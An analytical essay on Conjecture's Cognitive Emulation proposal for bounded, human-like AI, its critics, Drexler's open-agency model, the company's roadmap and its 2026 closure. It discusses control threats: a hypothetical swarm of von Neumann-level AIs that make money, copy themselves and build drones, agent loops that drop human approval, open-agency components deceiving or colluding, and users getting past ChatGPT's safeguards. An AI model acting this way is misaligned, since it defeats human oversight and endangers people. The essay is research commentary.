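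Conjecture meant this as a temporary measure. It wanted to use bounded systems to speed up alignment research, including work on formal solutions that would apply to AI far more intelligent than people. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (April 2023), Leahy also proposed using CoEms to produce enormous economic value and offering people whatever they wanted in return for not building AGI.

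### The argument from human institutions

The case for setting the limit at human level runs as follows:

1. Laws, companies and other institutions cope reasonably well with people, whose abilities fall within a familiar range.
2. Builders can show that a CoEm stays within that range.
3. The safeguards that work for people will therefore work for CoEms.

Conjecture thought ordinary law would fail for AGI because the law assumes limits on ability that nobody could ensure an AGI kept to. A bank vault, for instance, is designed to resist burglars who need hours to drill through it. CoEms are convenient to use for the same reason. Leahy and Alfour wrote in 2024 that institutions are already adapted to human cognition, so systems that emulate it should fit in without much trouble.

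Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, rejected the first premise in a comment on the proposal. He thought the world was in danger largely because people do not know how to build safe institutions out of humans. He said corporate leaders were racing to build AI to embarrass a competitor, and even organisations founded for AI safety were making AI more capable and handing it to companies like Microsoft. He quoted Conjecture's own complaint that most other developers were racing.

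Another reader answered that food companies no longer knowingly put poison in food and that medicine now does more good than harm, both big improvements on Victorian times. A third replied that some food companies deliberately add sesame, which can be dangerous to people with allergies, so that nobody can blame them for failing to keep it out. This is a good example of Dai's point, since ordinary human intelligence is enough to follow a safety rule while defeating its purpose.

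Conjecture had claimed less than Dai's objection suggests. It said that humans are not inherently aligned and might not stay safe under extreme conditions, but that people have long experience of where human thinking works tolerably and where the damage stays within acceptable limits. That is a fair description of shoplifting or careless accounting but a poor one of arms races, and a company that replaced its staff with CoEms could keep racing as before.

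The argument also assumes that people behave well because their abilities are limited. Conjecture acknowledged in a footnote that the law also relies on emotional and cultural constraints, and on people's wish to protect themselves. Shame or fear of prison may stop a clerk who knows how to steal from the till. Yet in the same proposal Conjecture expected that builders could mostly leave emotions, values and desires out of a CoEm, and Leahy told Greenberg that it would have no emotions or personality. Leaving them out removes greed, but also shame and fear. One possible answer is that a system with no wishes of its own needs no deterrent and the law can deter its user instead, but this works only while a person is directing the system.

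Another safeguard in humans is that most people give up. Leahy repeated a friend's description of people as wind-up toys that pursue a goal for a certain number of steps and then stop. He expected AI systems to be more like speedrunners, players who devote huge effort to finishing a video game a little faster. In the proposal, Conjecture had cited speedrunners as evidence that human-like thinking can serve almost any goal. If a CoEm had a speedrunner's persistence and never got tired or bored, it would reason like a human but lack one of the main limits on human ambition.

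### The replacement test

Conjecture's test of replacing people with CoEms checks whether familiar safeguards still hold. The test is stricter than it may seem, because a safeguard can depend on differences between people as well as on each person's abilities.

Suppose a company requires two clerks to approve every large payment. Each clerk misses 5% of fraudulent invoices, and they make their mistakes independently, so one fraud in 400 gets past both (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%). Now suppose the company replaces both clerks with copies of one CoEm that also misses 5%. If the copies reason identically from the same information, they miss the same invoices, and one fraud in 20 gets through, which is 20 times as many as before.

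The company could avoid this by using two differently built systems, or by replacing only one clerk. But it would have to know that its rule depended on the clerks making mistakes independently, and institutions rarely write down everything they depend on. A department may also rely on its staff being slow, which gives a manager time to notice a run of odd payments before the money is gone. Passing the replacement test for one job therefore doesn't show that a CoEm would pass it for a whole department, much less for "any scheme" that involves people, which was what Conjecture wanted.

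### Showing that a system stays at human level

One problem with the second premise is that human minds are themselves hard to understand and correct. People give inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning, hold on to beliefs against the evidence and fall for propaganda. Conjecture described them as only "sorta, kinda, sometimes" corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. A critic of the proposal argued that developers should aim for something better than human from the start.

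One reply was that some people are open and easy to correct, so it should be possible to build CoEms like them. Another was that engineers can erase a program's memory, restore an earlier version, or run it through the same situation thousands of times with small changes, none of which anyone can do with an employee. These are real advantages, although reruns can still miss a fault that appears only in a situation nobody thought to try. It also helps that Conjecture wanted to copy the steps people can explain to one another, which are easier to follow than the rest of human thought.

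The human limit is unclear, though. Leahy said that CoEms could not invent any technology that John von Neumann could not have invented. Von Neumann, a mathematician who also worked in physics and computing, is often cited as the cleverest person who ever lived. Leahy considered this limit important because he thought some technologies beyond it would be extremely dangerous.

But what a person can do depends heavily on the methods available. A reader of the proposal noted that people were bad at arithmetic until they had positional numerals, in which a digit's place determines its value. Schoolchildren could then do calculations that had once needed an expert, even though human brains had not changed. A CoEm that discovered an equally useful method could become much more capable through entirely human-like steps. The language models inside it would also give it far more knowledge than any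 person has. Greenberg pointed out that ChatGPT had read more than any human.

Leahy and Alfour later described in more practical terms how to bound a system that keeps learning. They based their description on Voyager, a research project in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft by writing short programs called skills. One skill might craft a chest and another mine coal, and later skills could use earlier ones. GPT-4 never controlled the game directly, so everything it learned was in code that people could read. Leahy and Alfour imagined a similar system that would operate an ordinary computer. They wrote that it would be quite unsafe by default, since nothing would limit what it might learn, but people could review each skill before it ran, pause it while it ran, and study the record afterwards.

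This gives a bound that people can inspect, but inspection gets harder as the system learns, because skills affect one another. With 1,000 skills there are 499,500 possible pairs, and a dangerous combination might involve three or four skills. Leahy and Alfour criticised Voyager for accumulating badly designed skills, such as one for mining exactly five coal ores. They regarded keeping such a library clean as the main problem at that stage of their plan.

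### A thousand copies

Suppose builders solve all this, and no CoEm ever takes a step that a clever person could not take. It would still be software, so its owner could copy it and run it faster. If 1,000 copies work at ten times human speed, then in one year they do

1,000 × 10 × 1 = 10,000 person-years of work,

or about 27 person-years a day. Even this assumes office hours. An employee works about 2,000 hours a year, and a year has 8,760, so copies that never slept would do nearly 44,000 employee-years.

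The copies can't divide up all kinds of work, because some steps have to wait for others. If a project contains *S* years of work that must be done in sequence and *P* years that can be shared out evenly, the copies need

*T* = *S*/10 + *P*/10,000 years.

A project of 10,000 person-years with 100 years of sequential work would take the copies 10 + 0.99, or about 11 years. A thousand people would need about 110. Laboratory experiments and construction would slow the copies down further, since physical processes such as crystal growth take the same time however fast the scientist works. But even finishing such a project in 11 years instead of 110 would be well outside what existing institutions are used to.

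Leahy's own argument from human science makes this a problem for the von Neumann limit. If thousands of people can build a laptop that none of them could build alone, a thousand CoEms could invent things that neither a single CoEm nor von Neumann could have invented. Defining the limit as what von Neumann could have done with 10,000 years and a thousand equally clever colleagues would avoid the problem, but that limit would rule out very little.

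Leahy knew how powerful such a group could be. Earlier in the same conversation, he had asked Greenberg to imagine thousands of AIs that were as intelligent as von Neumann, had no mercy, never needed sleep and reasoned ten times as fast as a person. He thought 1,000 of them would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least to start a third world war. Greenberg suggested taking it in stages. The AIs could plausibly make a billion dollars, use it to create 100,000 more of themselves, and then build an army of drones. Yet Leahy later said that a CoEm should let a person work like 1,000 AIs of human ability, rather than turn the person into a single AI 1,000 times as clever.

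The two groups of a thousand differ in whether they pursue goals. The first was told to make as much money as possible and worked unsupervised. Leahy said that a CoEm would not be an agent, and that a human would supply the will to use it. By his account, then, human-level ability would not be enough to make a large group of CoEms safe. Their safety would depend on their having no goals and on a person staying in charge.

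Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) dealt with this by ruling out "autonomous agents or swarms". A human would oversee a system that could build a component for any human-level task. But one person can't oversee very much. If checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it, checking the 10,000 person-years would keep 1,000 reviewers busy for the whole year. They could check samples or have other CoEms do the checking, but then the human would no longer be following every step.

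A strict limit on numbers and speed would avoid the problem but give up most of the benefit. One reader asked why anyone would build a single human-level AI that runs at human speed when they could hire somebody. Such an AI would have some advantages, including that it would keep a causal trace and would not need sleep. But Conjecture hoped that CoEms would vastly accelerate alignment research. If solving alignment took 5,000 person-years of work that could be divided up, the thousand fast copies could finish in six months, while ten copies at human speed would need 500 years. The limit would have to be high enough to finish in time and low enough for people to stay in control, and nobody has shown that such a limit exists.

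### Putting the system in a loop

Leahy told Greenberg that a simple way to break the bound was to put a CoEm in a loop. His example was AutoGPT, a 2023 program that turned GPT-4 into an agent. It prompted GPT-4 for a plan to reach some goal, carried out the first step, added the result to the prompt and requested the next step. Leahy had once told it to do an impressive piece of science. It searched the web for promising fields, chose cancer research, saved a note about a class of compounds to its long-term memory and began looking for papers on them. By default he had to approve every command, but AutoGPT also had a continuous mode that ran commands without approval.

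Leahy expected it to be fatal if someone put a CoEm in such a loop and told it to build nanotechnology, machines the size of molecules. Each step might still be human-like and have a perfect causal trace, but the loop would keep setting the next goal, a job Conjecture had reserved for a person. Bounding each step would not limit where thousands of steps could lead.

He also warned that breaking the safety guarantees would often make the system stronger. Requiring human approval, for example, slows a system down. If the system takes 6 seconds for a step and a person takes 60 seconds to approve it, the system completes one step every 66 seconds. Without the approval, it completes 11 steps in the same time. Anyone in a hurry therefore has a good reason to remove the safeguard, and may do so a hundred times without anything going wrong. According to one critic's account of the April interview,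 Leahy also expected that somebody could make a CoEm superhuman just by changing some of its settings, and thought this would be fatal too.

Less drastic loops might be acceptable. A program could stop after 20 steps and ask for permission to continue, which would make it somewhat more like a wind-up toy that runs down on its own. For this to work, the user would have to understand what the 20 steps had achieved and avoid raising the limit to a number as high as 20,000.

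Conjecture never presented CoEms as a solution to misuse. It wrote that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a catastrophe, and that it aimed to reach a point where "it is possible to not blow things up". In July it described this as moving from the risk of misalignment to the risk of misuse. That would be a considerable improvement, because laws and police can restrain people but not a network that has learned the wrong goal. But if one misuse could kill everyone, ordinary policing would not be enough, because it does not prevent every crime.

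Leahy imagined a system that was safe for anyone who followed a "200-page safety manual" but deadly if it leaked, because somebody would remove the protections. He therefore thought its owners would need government-level security and should publish nothing that would help others copy it. They would then use the system to find a design that nobody could misuse, if such a design is possible. In 2024, Leahy and Alfour still listed misuse and negligence as unsolved, and their plan assumed that humanity would choose not to go straight for superintelligence.

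Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell a carefully bounded system from an opaque network, so the public has to take the owner's word that the system is bounded. Outside inspectors could help if the owner trusted them with details it considered too dangerous to publish.

### Drexler's open agencies

The most similar plan, Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, came out at about the same time. It also proposed replacing one powerful, opaque agent with an organised group of parts. Drexler had been working towards the idea for years. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questioned the usual picture of advanced AI as a single rational mind pursuing a goal, and described many separate AI services instead.

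An open agency works rather like a well-run public body. To build a factory, for example, people would give several AI models the goal, and each would propose plans. Other models would criticise and compare the plans. People would use the criticism to choose one plan and reject the rest, so no model could count on having its own plan adopted. Specialised systems would then carry out the chosen plan a little at a time, each with its own budget and deadline, while independent monitors checked the results and suggested changes.

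A CoEm's parts have to reason in human-like ways and stay near human ability. Drexler instead limits the parts' roles, time and money, and lets them be as capable and opaque as anyone likes. His plan is therefore easier to carry out with existing models and doesn't require a definition of human-level thinking, but he has to worry much more about the parts deceiving people or conspiring with one another.

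Drexler's answer was to deliberately make AI systems different from one another, which he argued could almost guarantee that they would fail to cooperate against people. He argued that large human conspiracies are already hard to keep together because somebody defects. The two clerks show why diversity could work, since two different systems with independent 5% error rates miss far fewer frauds than two copies of one system. But developers train most language models on much the same text by similar methods, so it may take real effort to make their mistakes independent.

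Drexler also replied to the objection that dividing AI into services either leaves out the essential part of intelligence or puts a complete, dangerous AGI inside one of the services. He said this mixed up two of his arguments. The argument about conspiracies was about how easily cooperation among very intelligent systems breaks down, so it did not require any system to have limited intelligence.

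His readers were more troubled by failures that need no conspiracy. A company of decent people can still pollute a river. Similarly, every part of an open agency might do its job honestly while the whole drifted towards winning larger budgets, because plans that brought in more money would tend to survive. One defender answered that the agency would keep records and that people would stop using any model they caught lying. The critic replied that he had already assumed the models were honest and was asking about the system as a whole.

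People could correct such a drift by choosing among plans, but their choice may carry less information than it seems to. Somebody who reads 200 plans and picks the best provides about 7.6 bits of information (log₂ 200). A two-page plan contains thousands of bits, so the models determine nearly all of it. One reader suggested showing people two versions at a time and revising after each choice. Reading the same 200 plans as 100 pairs would yield up to 100 bits. That is a better use of the person's time, though most of the plan would still come from the models.

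The same problem applies to CoEms, as does Leahy's point at MIT about thinking that happens outside the network. A CoEm's surroundings would include its stored skills, its user and perhaps 999 copies of itself. Showing that each component stays within human limits would not show what the components could do together. Conjecture's readable components should make their combined behavior easier to study than Drexler's opaque ones would. A builder could combine them with Drexler's budgets and deadlines, which would help limit the loops and copies that Conjecture's design leaves to the user's judgment.

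Neither plan controls what other people build. Drexler wrote that the world would still need defences against dangerous agents, including agents that follow human orders, and that setting up these defences might require a degree of cooperation that is hard to achieve.

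## What Conjecture built and what critics asked

In its February 2023 proposal, Conjecture described what a CoEm should be like but deliberately left out nearly everything about how to build one. On 9 March, two users of the forum LessWrong, Orpheus16 and NicholasKees (2023), published *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, a list they had drawn up with a third reader. They asked which building blocks Conjecture would start from, what past work had shown that people can build powerful systems they understand, and for an example of an experiment that would count as CoEm research. They suspected that the instruction to minimise Magic was central to the proposal, but Conjecture had barely explained it. They also asked whether CoEms could compete with systems full of Magic, or whether the plan would work only if governments banned such systems.

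Leahy replied that these were great questions and that Conjecture planned to publish a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. It does not seem to have done so. Another reader later asked under *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* whether the answers were still coming, and as of August 2026 nobody had replied to him.

Orpheus16 and NicholasKees had accepted that Conjecture might have to keep some answers secret. Secrecy is a fair reason for not publishing technical methods, but a poor one for not saying whether the plan depended on governments or how many researchers were working on it. Over the next two years, Conjecture indirectly answered some of the questions in documents written for other purposes.

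### Predicting what a system will be able to do

One of the harder questions was whether people who understood a CoEm on the day they finished it would know what it could do after a year of learning. They might not, just as neuroscientists who completely understood a two-year-old's brain could say what she can do now but not what she will be able to do at thirty. The closest thing to an answer was the library of reviewable skills in the 2024 roadmap. Reviewing each new skill helps, but a user can also put old skills to new uses.

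The list also included an argument from someone named Charlotte. She argued that humans and advanced AIs can both carry out any computation in principle, so it makes little sense to ask whether a system has a certain ability at all. She thought the useful question is whether it can finish the task in a reasonable time with few enough errors, and that this would be about as hard to predict for an understandable AI as for any other.

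Errors add up over a long task, as they do over a long chain of thought. If a system gets each of 100 steps right with probability *p*, its chance of completing the whole task is *p*¹⁰⁰:

- at *p* = 0.99, it succeeds 37% of the time
- at *p* = 0.999, it succeeds 90% of the time
- at *p* = 0.9999, it succeeds 99% of the time

A small gain in reliability can therefore turn a task that the system usually fails into one that it nearly always completes, without anyone giving it a new kind of step. This is awkward for Conjecture, which wanted its components to be as reliable as possible. As they became more reliable, the system's own mistakes would limit it less, and more of the limit would have to come from elsewhere, such as a person who decides which tasks it may start.

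### Boundedness by degrees

A former intern filled in some of the missing detail with a description of Conjecture's thinking. He wrote it while working there in the summer of 2023 and published it about six months later, after people at the company had commented on a draft. He tried to describe their views in a way they would recognise as their own, and did not necessarily share them all.

On his account, a system can be more or less bounded. Its builders make it more bounded whenever they move reasoning out of a large language model into small steps that people can read and check, or replace the largest model in it with a smaller one. Conjecture's short-term aim was only to show that this could be done. Its long-term plan was to repeat the process until the opaque parts were small enough.

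In a CoEm experiment, a researcher might take a job that GPT-4 does in one go, divide it into ten steps for a much smaller model, and see how much performance suffers. Conjecture could make progress this way without settling how much Magic a finished CoEm may contain.

But a program can be more bounded in one of these ways and less bounded in the other. Suppose one program uses a very large model to answer a single yes-or-no question, and another uses a small model to write three letters. The second program has the smaller black box but relies on it for much more. The former intern's account gives no rule for deciding which program is more bounded, and no unit for measuring the difference.

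Conjecture had meanwhile partly answered the question about building blocks in its July 2023 introduction. It planned libraries of "human-level AI macros", meaning reusable routines for particular tasks, supported by small models trained for a purpose instead of the most intelligent model available. It also ruled out training a whole system end to end. Users would be able to read and edit a system's method. Conjecture wrote that, to its knowledge, no other AI architecture both limited a system's capabilities and made it reason in ways people could follow, though it had credited Ought with similar ideas five months earlier.

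### The promise of perfect accuracy

By February 2024 the company had about 20 people and its first business customers. Leahy wrote that it was breaking tasks into primitive building blocks and combining language models with ordinary software to perform them. To make the blocks reliable, it fine-tuned existing models on selected examples, some of them synthetic. He wrote that a CoEm might be a worse poet than GPT-4 but would do ten simple tasks in order without ever failing. He listed interpretability among the ideas Conjecture had tried earlier and wrote of "many months of dead ends", without saying which ideas had led to them.

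Leahy claimed that the building blocks worked with "perfect accuracy". He gave no measurements and did not name a single block. The claim is also stronger than any ordinary test could support. If a block fails with probability *f* each time, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 0.3% and *n* is 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures is about 5%. So 1,000 successes in a row are only enough to be fairly confident that a block fails less than 0.3% of the time. A job made of ten such blocks might still go wrong in 3% of cases, which may be acceptable for payment reminders but not for prescriptions.

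Programmers can sometimes go beyond testing and prove that a routine for sorting a list always sorts it. Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model reading a customer's email. Leahy also wrote that a CoEm able to do a task once could do it any number of times. With the randomness turned off, a model should give the same reply to the same email, but that doesn't guarantee a good reply when the next customer writes a different one.

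### The five phases of the roadmap

In December 2024 Leahy and Alfour set out a longer plan for what they now called cognitive software. They meant programs for jobs that you could describe on a sheet of paper and give to an intern, but could not yet write in ordinary code. The plan had five phases, which they expected to overlap.

| Phase | Aim | State in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Make programs that use language models easy to write and run | Tactics, a web platform open to users |
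| 2. Language design | A programming language with language models built in | CTAC, an early version |
| 3. Horizontal scaling | Add many simple skills without losing control of the whole | Some debugging tools, for internal use |
| 4. Vertical scaling | Teach a model harder things while tracking what it learns | Research on further training of existing models |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Programs that solve hard problems by human methods | Some work done, few details published |

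In February, Leahy had called the company "all in on CoEm". Ten months later, CoEm was the final phase, and he and Alfour introduced it as something "worth speculating" about. They kept the goal, but the product they were offering was much more ordinary.

They had found that their researchers lost more time to databases, logins and other chores than to a lack of ideas. Tactics took care of these chores. Its simplest example was one line long:

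`selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")`

The line asks a language model for an animal and stores the reply. Tactics also made every such program available for other software to call over the internet. A longer program could mix requests like this with ordinary code. For example, a shopkeeper who wants to chase unpaid bills might divide the job as follows:

1. Ordinary code finds every invoice that is more than 30 days late.
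2. A language model reads the customer's last email and answers one question, whether the customer disputes the bill.
3. Ordinary code sends disputed bills to the shopkeeper and prepares a standard reminder for everyone else.
4. The model writes a friendly opening sentence for each reminder, knowing only the customer's name and the amount.
5. The shopkeeper reads the reminders and approves them.

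Only steps 2 and 4 involve Magic. If a customer who disputed a bill gets a reminder anyway, the shopkeeper can look up the model's answer at step 2 and see that the model misread the email. Step 4 could produce a rude sentence but could not change the amount owed, because ordinary code fills that in.

Tactics made this sort of program convenient to write but did not require it. The shopkeeper could just as easily have written a single line telling a model to deal with all the late invoices. Users could also switch between models from different companies. This was useful, but it meant that the opaque part of a program, the model, usually belonged to another company, which might change it without notice.

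### A language for controlling models

CTAC, short for Cognitive Tactics, was meant to give programmers more control. Leahy and Alfour took the idea from Ltac, a language that mathematicians and programmers use to write computer-checked proofs. Ltac has a command, "try", that attempts a step and restores the proof to its earlier state if the step fails. In most languages, a programmer would have to save and restore that state by hand. Cognitive software could use the same command to recover from a model's bad answer, but the command could not unsend an email that the program had already sent.

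Some other features they wanted bear directly on boundedness. A CTAC program would control exactly how much information each request to a model contained. It could also check the record of its recent steps and pause for a person if something seemed wrong. This would guard against a program running in a loop for hours, provided that the check detects the problem.

Two further commands were only ideas. "Reflect" would have a model read the record of what the system had just done and write down its thoughts. Those thoughts would be another explanation written by a language model, so they would be no more trustworthy than the chains of thought that researchers have tested. "Reify" would turn a successful record into a new, reusable program. Each use would make the system more capable, so the command would need at least as much human review as the skills that GPT-4 wrote for itself in Minecraft.

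To keep a growing collection of programs under control, Leahy and Alfour wanted to revive old measures of how complicated software is. They mentioned cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a program. For a simple program it is

*M* = number of yes-or-no decisions + 1

The five-step invoice program makes two decisions in ordinary code, whether the invoice is late and whether the customer disputes it, so *M* is 3. The one-line version makes all its decisions inside the language model, where the formula doesn't count them, so *M* is 1, the lowest possible score. The less bounded program would therefore get the better score. Leahy and Alfour said such measures needed improving, but an improved measure would have to include what happens inside the model, which nobody can read.

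### Teaching a model one fact at a time

The fourth phase dealt with this problem more directly. Some jobs are too quick, or depend too much on style, to divide into written steps, so the model itself has to learn them. Developers usually give it many examples and hope it learns the right thing. Leahy and Alfour wanted a procedure for adding one piece of knowledge, checking whether the model has learned it and what else has changed, and undoing the change if the result is not what they intended.

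This would not work fully on an existing model, because nobody knows everything it has already learned. They wrote that reverse engineering such a model "seems hopeless", a stronger claim against ambitious interpretability than Conjecture had made in its proposal. Yet they were evidently still willing to study networks for narrower purposes, because they had built internal tools that analysed them to help find faults in prompts.

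Their more radical idea was an "Empty Language Model". Its builders would first train it only on patterns, such as how sentences and arguments fit together, and then add the facts it needed. A model for invoices would learn accounting but no chemistry. They worried that even programmers' comments in code could teach current models about human psychology. If it worked, this would be one of the more convincing ways to limit a system, because its builders would have a list of everything they had taught it.

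It is unclear whether anyone can separate patterns from facts so neatly. "If you drop a cup, it falls" could be either. Ordinary text also contains both, so the builders would need an enormous supply of text about invented people and places. A model that reasons well might also infer some of the facts they left out. Leahy and Alfour said training such a model was too expensive for them, so the idea remained untested. They concentrated instead on predicting what existing models would learn from further training. They reported significant progress but published no results with the roadmap.

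Conjecture said least about cognitive emulation (CoEm) itself. One proposed milestone was to collect the techniques that mathematicians pass on mostly by word of mouth and put them into reusable software. This is a good example of the idea, since a proof technique is a human method that improves when it is written down. But Conjecture left the questions of what human cognition is and how to emulate it for "another day".

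### The end of the company

Conjecture followed the roadmap with two tutorials that December. One explained how to make a text-based game with Tactics, and the other how to copy Infinite Craft, a game in which players combine items to make new ones. In April 2025 these were still the newest articles on its website. They would have helped a beginner learn Tactics, but neither game tested whether people could predict and limit what a system would do.

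The company was also running short of money. According to Endole, its cash fell by £4.8 million during 2024 to £2.86 million, and its staff shrank from 25 to 21. At that rate, the remaining cash would have run out in about seven months. Black, a lead author of the polytope paper, had resigned as a director on 20 December 2023, eight weeks before Leahy announced that the company was all in on CoEm. By January 2026 Leahy was the company's only listed officer, though it was still active.

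In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit he had advised, as its US director. Conjecture does not appear to have released a CoEm, or any major new research on one, in 2025 or 2026. It also does not appear to have ever published a measurement of how bounded any of its systems was. Conjecture may have kept some results secret under its infohazard policy, and its business customers may have seen more than the public did.

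The closure is weak evidence about the idea, because a company with 21 employees can run out of money before finishing a good project, particularly one its founders expected to be slow. But it leaves Leahy's 2024 claims unsupported, because nobody outside the company can check whether its building blocks were reliable or whether dividing up a task made the whole system more predictable.

### Competing with the agents of 2026

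One objection to CoEm is that systems with human-designed steps usually perform worse than systems that learn their own. A reader of the former intern's account made this objection, writing that he did not see how CoEms could be as powerful as black boxes, and that some companies would keep using black boxes even if most switched to understandable AI.

Events since then have mostly supported his view. The strongest AI agents of 2026 depend on large networks that determine how to divide up a task themselves, and nobody has produced a CoEm nearly as capable as these agents. In *AI #195*, a November edition of his AI newsletter, Zvi (2026) recommended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for the hardest and most complex tasks and also listed new models from OpenAI and Google. He thought that AI able to do all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued, though it also might not.

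However, ordinary software runs these agents' commands, stores their notes and records what they do, and much of their output is code that people can read. In this respect, AI developers have built something rather like the outside of a CoEm. They have kept the tools and logs because those make the agents more useful. But they have mostly left the choice of steps to the network, and Conjecture wanted people to understand and control that choice. The readable parts around the network have therefore not made these agents bounded.

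Leahy had a commercial answer to the objection. In 2024 he called CoEm the AI that businesses actually want to buy, since they want a system that does exactly what they tell it. Whether they would pay for it depends on the alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance that comes with a safer way of building AI. Say a CoEm costs *t* more per job than an opaque agent, the agent makes mistakes at a rate *e*₁, the CoEm at a lower rate *e*₂, and each mistake costs the buyer *H*. The CoEm is the better buy if

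*t* < (*e*₁ − *e*₂) × *H*

Suppose a CoEm costs £2 more per job than an opaque agent, a mistake costs £100, and the CoEm gets one job in 1,000 wrong. The CoEm is then the better buy if the agent gets more than 2.1% of jobs wrong. If a new version of the agent gets only 1% wrong, the CoEm saves 90p per job in mistakes, which doesn't cover the extra £2. Every improvement in the reliability of opaque models therefore weakened the commercial case for CoEms, even if nobody understood those models any better.

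The formula also leaves out harm to anyone except the buyer. In the same newsletter, Zvi noted another rise in incidents that disrupted computer systems. The explanations included AI overloading a system and hurried security patches crashing one. The people harmed by such failures often didn't choose the AI, and a buyer who doesn't pay for the damage has no reason to count it. The same is true, on a much larger scale, of the catastrophes Conjecture feared. Developers of safer systems can win customers by preventing those customers' losses, but they need help from the law to be rewarded for protecting everyone else.

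### A plan that depended on regulation

The former intern replied that CoEm was never supposed to win an open race. Most safety researchers try to keep the alignment tax low, because companies would otherwise ignore their methods. He said Conjecture instead assumed that governments would control how companies build advanced AI and would stop anyone from building a more competitive but unsafe kind. Its engineers could then choose the whole design and accept a large loss of performance. He knew of only two other plans that made similar assumptions, one of them a proposal by Max Tegmark and others for provably safe AI.

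Conjecture's documents support this. In July 2023 the company wrote that its systems would not be as powerful as superintelligence, "and this is the point", because it believed there was no safe way to build autonomous black boxes at that level. In its 2024 roadmap, Conjecture assumed that humanity would decide not to go straight for superintelligence, and for the policy side Leahy and Alfour referred readers to a separate plan, *A Narrow Path*. Conjecture had also proposed putting the most advanced AI development into a single international project. Together these answer the March 2023 question about competition, although Conjecture made the answer less clear by talking about a product that businesses already wanted.

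This reply meets the objection, but it makes the plan depend on a ban on superintelligence, which is harder to get than a good design. The former intern said Conjecture was encouraged by earlier cases of strict control, such as international limits on human cloning research and the Covid lockdowns. These cases show that governments can act firmly, but they are less reassuring about AI, because few companies were making large profits from human cloning and the lockdowns were temporary. A ban on superintelligence would have to hold while the technology became cheaper and more valuable.

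It also raises the question of what CoEm would be for. If governments could stop everyone from building dangerous AI, people would already be much safer without CoEm. Its main use would then be to make the ban easier to live with, by providing some of the benefits of advanced AI while researchers worked on alignment. Those benefits would matter, because a ban that offers people nothing may not last. But a CoEm could not provide them until someone had built one, so it could not do much to bring about the ban.

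Readers of the intern's account disagreed with Conjecture about how to get such rules. The intern reported that the company was wary of evals because they might make the existing way of building AI look safe enough. One reader replied that evals would be the central evidence for anyone who wanted a pause, since a government is more likely to act if tests have shown that a model can help make a biological weapon. Another pointed out that someone may later find a cheap way to make a model more capable after it has passed its tests, and that persuading people to delete a model is harder than stopping them from training it. A third thought that Conjecture, whose pessimism was a minority view even among safety researchers, should do more to test whether it was right before acting against potential allies.

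A law that allowed bounded systems and banned unbounded ones would also need a way to tell them apart. On the intern's account, a system is more bounded if its largest network is smaller and if more of its reasoning happens in steps that people can check. Network size is easy to measure, but small networks keep improving, so a size that is safe one year may not be safe a few years later. The amount of checkable reasoning is more relevant, but there is no agreed way to measure it. An inspector could ask the builders to list a hundred things their system cannot do, then give skilled testers a month to make it do them. Several successes would show that the builders did not know the system's limits, while no successes would be only modest evidence that they did. Conjecture needed such a test more than most AI companies because its plan relied on governments enforcing the difference.

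Leahy now works on the political half of the plan. According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, banning the development of superintelligence can prevent the extinction risk that leading experts have warned about. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the first bill in the US Congress that would ban it. Such a ban could succeed even if nobody ever builds a CoEm.

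## What the shift says about trusting opaque networks

Someone can campaign for a ban on superintelligence and still expect researchers to understand neural networks one day. Conjecture's change of direction is ambiguous in the same way. It might express any of three claims:

- Today's opaque networks come with no guarantees about what they will do.
- Interpretability will not supply those guarantees before AGI arrives, because there is too little time and companies have the wrong incentives.
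- Nobody will ever be able to trust a network produced by training, however long people study it.

These claims have different consequences. If today's networks merely lack guarantees, more interpretability research is a reasonable response. If the guarantees will come too late, developers need another design or more time. If nobody can ever trust trained networks, developers should not build powerful AI out of them.

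### What Conjecture said

Conjecture wrote in its proposal that in the dominant way of building AI there were "absolutely no guarantees nor understanding of what is being created". A footnote defined this approach as big pretrained models plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other junk", so the criticism doesn't apply to every neural network. On Clearer Thinking, Leahy gave the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI's engineers had tried very hard to stop it saying bad things, but Twitter users got round their efforts in two hours. Leahy didn't blame carelessness, because he thought nobody knew how to do better.

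The claim about time follows from two estimates Leahy gave in that interview, though Conjecture never stated it in one sentence. He guessed that if the greatest physicists switched from string theory to neural networks, they would figure them out in about ten years. He also expected one of three outcomes within a couple of years: uncontrolled agents would kill everyone, governments would slow AI down, or some lab would build a system that was safe if its users followed the instructions. On those estimates, even physicists who started immediately would not finish in time. The part about incentives comes from his MIT talk. More than three years later, none of his outcomes has clearly arrived, so his timing was too pessimistic, but nobody has fully explained a large language model either.

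Leahy called the problem solvable, and the same guess about physicists is the best evidence that he did not think it was permanent. The guess was an offhand remark about something he knew would not happen, so the ten-year figure means little, but he is unlikely to have made it if he thought trained networks were beyond understanding. CoEm also kept some networks. A later page on Conjecture's website described building AI by component, "using LLMs sparingly".

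Some of Conjecture's statements could be read as saying that nobody could ever trust an opaque network. The proposal called the current paradigm "intrinsically dangerous", although it was referring to the race to make AI as general and powerful as possible, as quickly as possible. In July 2023 the company wrote that there was no safe way to build superintelligent autonomous black boxes. In the 2024 roadmap, Leahy and Alfour said that reverse engineering an existing model seemed hopeless, which comes closest to that view. But the roadmap also proposed training an "Empty Language Model" whose builders would know everything they had taught it, which would be pointless if no trained network could be trusted.

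"Opaque" describes what people know about a network, so a network would stop being opaque if physicists fully explained it. Conjecture's statements fit the view that nobody should trust a powerful network while it is opaque, but they don't imply that every trained network has to stay opaque.

For Leahy, trust also depended on what could go wrong. He said that finding out what a model does by trying it might be acceptable for a chatbot that says silly things, but not for powerful agents that write code and manipulate people. Similarly, the owner of the maze robot could let it wander round an empty warehouse without knowing whether it steers towards lamps or exits, but would need to know before letting it carry medicine through a hospital.

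### Less room for unwanted goals

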